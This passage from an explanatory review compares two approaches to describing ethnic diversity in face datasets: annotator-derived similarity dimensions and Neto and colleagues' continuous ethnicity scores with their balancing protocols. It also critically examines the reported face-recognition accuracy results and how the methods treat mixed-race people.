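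Andrews and colleagues also trained a version that learns how much weight each annotator gives to each of the 22 dimensions. Its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8% when they deliberately matched judgements with the wrong annotators. The weights also differed systematically between annotators of different nationalities and ancestries. Removing the list of groups therefore doesn't remove the influence of the annotators' backgrounds, but this method makes it measurable.

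Familiar ethnic categories reappeared in the results. The researchers asked other people what the faces at the top of each dimension had in common. Some dimensions were about face shape, baldness or facial hair, but others matched "black", "white", "east asian" and "south asian". This may be because people notice these groups even when nobody names them, or because Andrews and colleagues used FairFace's classifier to select faces from a range of ethnic groups. For future work, they suggest choosing faces by country of residence, which would help to separate the two explanations.

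The ethnic dimensions they list don't include Latino, Middle Eastern or Southeast Asian. Observers and classifiers in other studies also have trouble identifying these groups, which supports the view that the categories have no consistent look.

With this method, annotators can place a new face on a dimension by comparing it with a row of example faces, without knowing what the dimension represents. A dataset's creator can also estimate its variety from the average similarity between faces instead of counting groups. Andrews and colleagues found that 15 to 22 dimensions were needed to reproduce nearly all the variation in people's judgments of how similar faces are, whereas a skin-tone scale has only one.

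### How a continuous ethnicity score works

Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, keep the ethnic groups but replace all-or-nothing membership with a score. They worked with BUPT-BalancedFace, a training set of 1.3 million images of about 28,000 people, divided equally among African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They computed the scores in three steps:

1. They took an existing face recognition model, added a layer with one output for each group, and trained only that layer on the dataset's labels.
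2. They ran the resulting classifier on every image to get four probabilities, such as 0.7 Indian, 0.2 Caucasian, 0.1 Asian and 0 African.
3. They averaged the probabilities over all of a person's images.

A group's score is the average, over everyone with that label, of the probability for the label. Two groups with the same number of people can have different scores, as in this invented example:

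| | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's score for their own label | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Group score | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Neto and colleagues would call this dataset unbalanced despite its equal head counts. They argue that a recognition model learns little from the two low-scoring people about the faces in the Indian part of a test. Their basic rule, Protocol A, repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest score. Here it would remove the person with 0.25, which raises the Indian score to 0.78, and then the person with 0.50, which raises it to 0.925. That would leave four Asian people and two Indian people, with almost equal group scores.

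Protocol B adds up the scores of a person's images instead of averaging them, so it favours people with many photographs. Someone with ten images that average 0.5 scores 5, while someone with three images that average 0.9 scores 2.7. Protocol C also adds up the scores of everyone in a group, then removes people from the group with the highest total.

### What the 65 models showed

Neto and colleagues created more than 20 reduced versions of their data and trained more than 65 face recognition models. They tested the models on RFW, which has the same four groups.

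They began by checking whether the score matters at all. They removed half of the people in one group and measured accuracy on that group's test faces:

| Group halved | Full dataset | Random half kept | Lowest-scoring half kept | Highest-scoring half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 93.38% | 91.92% | 89.95% | 92.78% |
| Indian | 94.88% | 94.02% | 93.78% | 94.68% |
| Asian | 94.22% | 92.95% | 93.00% | 93.00% |
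| Caucasian | 96.67% | 95.60% | 95.70% | 95.77% |

The choice of people made a difference of almost three percentage points for African faces, 0.9 points for Indian faces, and close to zero for Asian and Caucasian faces. The claim that some people contribute more than others to a group's accuracy therefore has good support for African faces, some for Indian faces, and almost none for the other two groups.

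The main experiment shrank the whole dataset with each protocol and compared the results with random removal, which keeps the head counts roughly equal. Each table cell gives the average accuracy over the four groups, followed by the standard deviation between groups in percentage points, where a lower value means accuracy is more even.

| People kept | Random removal | Protocol A | Protocol B | Protocol C |
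|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 94.86%, 1.27 | 94.87%, 1.17 | 95.02%, 1.24 | 94.85%, 1.27 |
| 24,500 | 94.36%, 1.39 | 94.65%, 1.13 | 94.80%, 0.97 | 94.62%, 1.33 |
| 21,000 | 93.85%, 1.44 | 94.01%, 1.11 | 94.73%, 1.11 | 94.17%, 1.60 |
| 14,000 | 91.75%, 1.62 | 91.75%, 0.55 | 92.96%, 1.60 | 92.73%, 1.57 |

Training on the full dataset gave 94.79% accuracy, with a spread of 1.39 between groups. Protocol B discarded one person in eight, leaving 24,500, and matched that accuracy with more even results. The error rate fell from 6.62% to 6.02% for African faces and rose from 3.33% to 3.82% for Caucasian faces. Neto and colleagues also report that the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's fell from 1.99 to 1.58.

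With 14,000 people, Protocol A cut the standard deviation to 0.55, the most even result in the table, but every group did worse than with the full dataset. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell most for Caucasian faces, the group that had done best. Their accuracy fell by 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for African faces.

Neto and colleagues conclude that balancing by score consistently beats balancing by head count, but their figures include exceptions. With 21,000 people, Protocol C gave less even results than random removal. With a larger network, ResNet-50, Protocols B and C were also less even than random removal, although their average accuracy was higher. With the still larger ResNet-100, all three protocols were both more accurate and more even than random removal.

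Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Each accuracy figure appears to be based on about 6,000 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points. The paper reports 68 results, so most settings probably had only one training run. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary when the settings stay the same.

It is also unclear whether the scores caused the improvement. Protocols B and C favour people with many photographs, so their models probably trained on more images than the models in the random comparison. Protocol A doesn't have this problem, but it removes different numbers of people from each group. With 14,000 people, it did 1.8 points worse than random removal on Caucasian faces and slightly worse on Indian faces, but about one point better on Asian and African faces. That could happen if it had simply removed more Caucasian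 people and fewer Asian and African people. A fairer comparison would remove as many people from each group as Protocol A does, but choose them at random.

Even if low scores identify wrong labels, correcting those labels can't account for the whole effect. To test this, the researchers moved each person to the group with their highest score and ran the protocols again. With 24,500 people, Protocol A still gave more even results than random removal (1.06 against 1.39).

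### Whether continuous scores escape categories

Neto and colleagues' scores come from a classifier trained on four all-or-nothing labels. If the dataset's creators drew the boundary of "Indian" in an odd place, the scores will reflect it. Because datasets draw these boundaries inconsistently, a classifier trained on another dataset could give the same person a different score. They warn that a high Caucasian score only means that the classifier easily groups an image with the dataset's other Caucasian images. The score measures typical appearance, not ancestry. The distances that Wei and colleagues measured inside FairFace's model in 2026 have a similar limitation.

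Probabilities also poorly describe people who fit none of the listed groups. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so Nadia, whose grandparents were Lebanese, might get 0.5 for Indian and 0.4 for Caucasian. Daniel, who has a Black mother and a White father, might get 0.5 for African and 0.4 for Caucasian. His scores would reflect his family fairly well, while hers would mean only that no group suited her. A blurred photograph could produce similar scores. Vote shares have the same ambiguity, but the people voting can be given a "none of these" option.

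The dimension scores in *A View From Somewhere* don't have to sum to a fixed total, so a face can score high on both the "black" and "white" dimensions, or low on all the ethnic ones.

Continuous scores could record mixed ancestry better than a single label does, but Neto and colleagues' protocols use only one of each person's four scores, the one for their existing label. Someone with 0.5 for African and 0.5 for Caucasian therefore counts as a weak example of one group rather than a member of both, and is among the first people the protocols remove. The researchers note that the low-scoring images include people who could belong to more than one group. A dataset balanced this way would probably have fewer mixed-race people than the original.

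Testing on RFW is unlikely to reveal any harm from this, because its creators also selected people who were easy to classify, and a model trained on typical faces should do well on them. The psychologists' portrait databases include mixed-race people, along with their self-reported backgrounds and strangers' ratings, so researchers could use them to check whether the scores reflect mixed ancestry. But most have only one neutral portrait of each person, so researchers would need new photographs to measure whether the protocols make recognition worse for mixed-race people.
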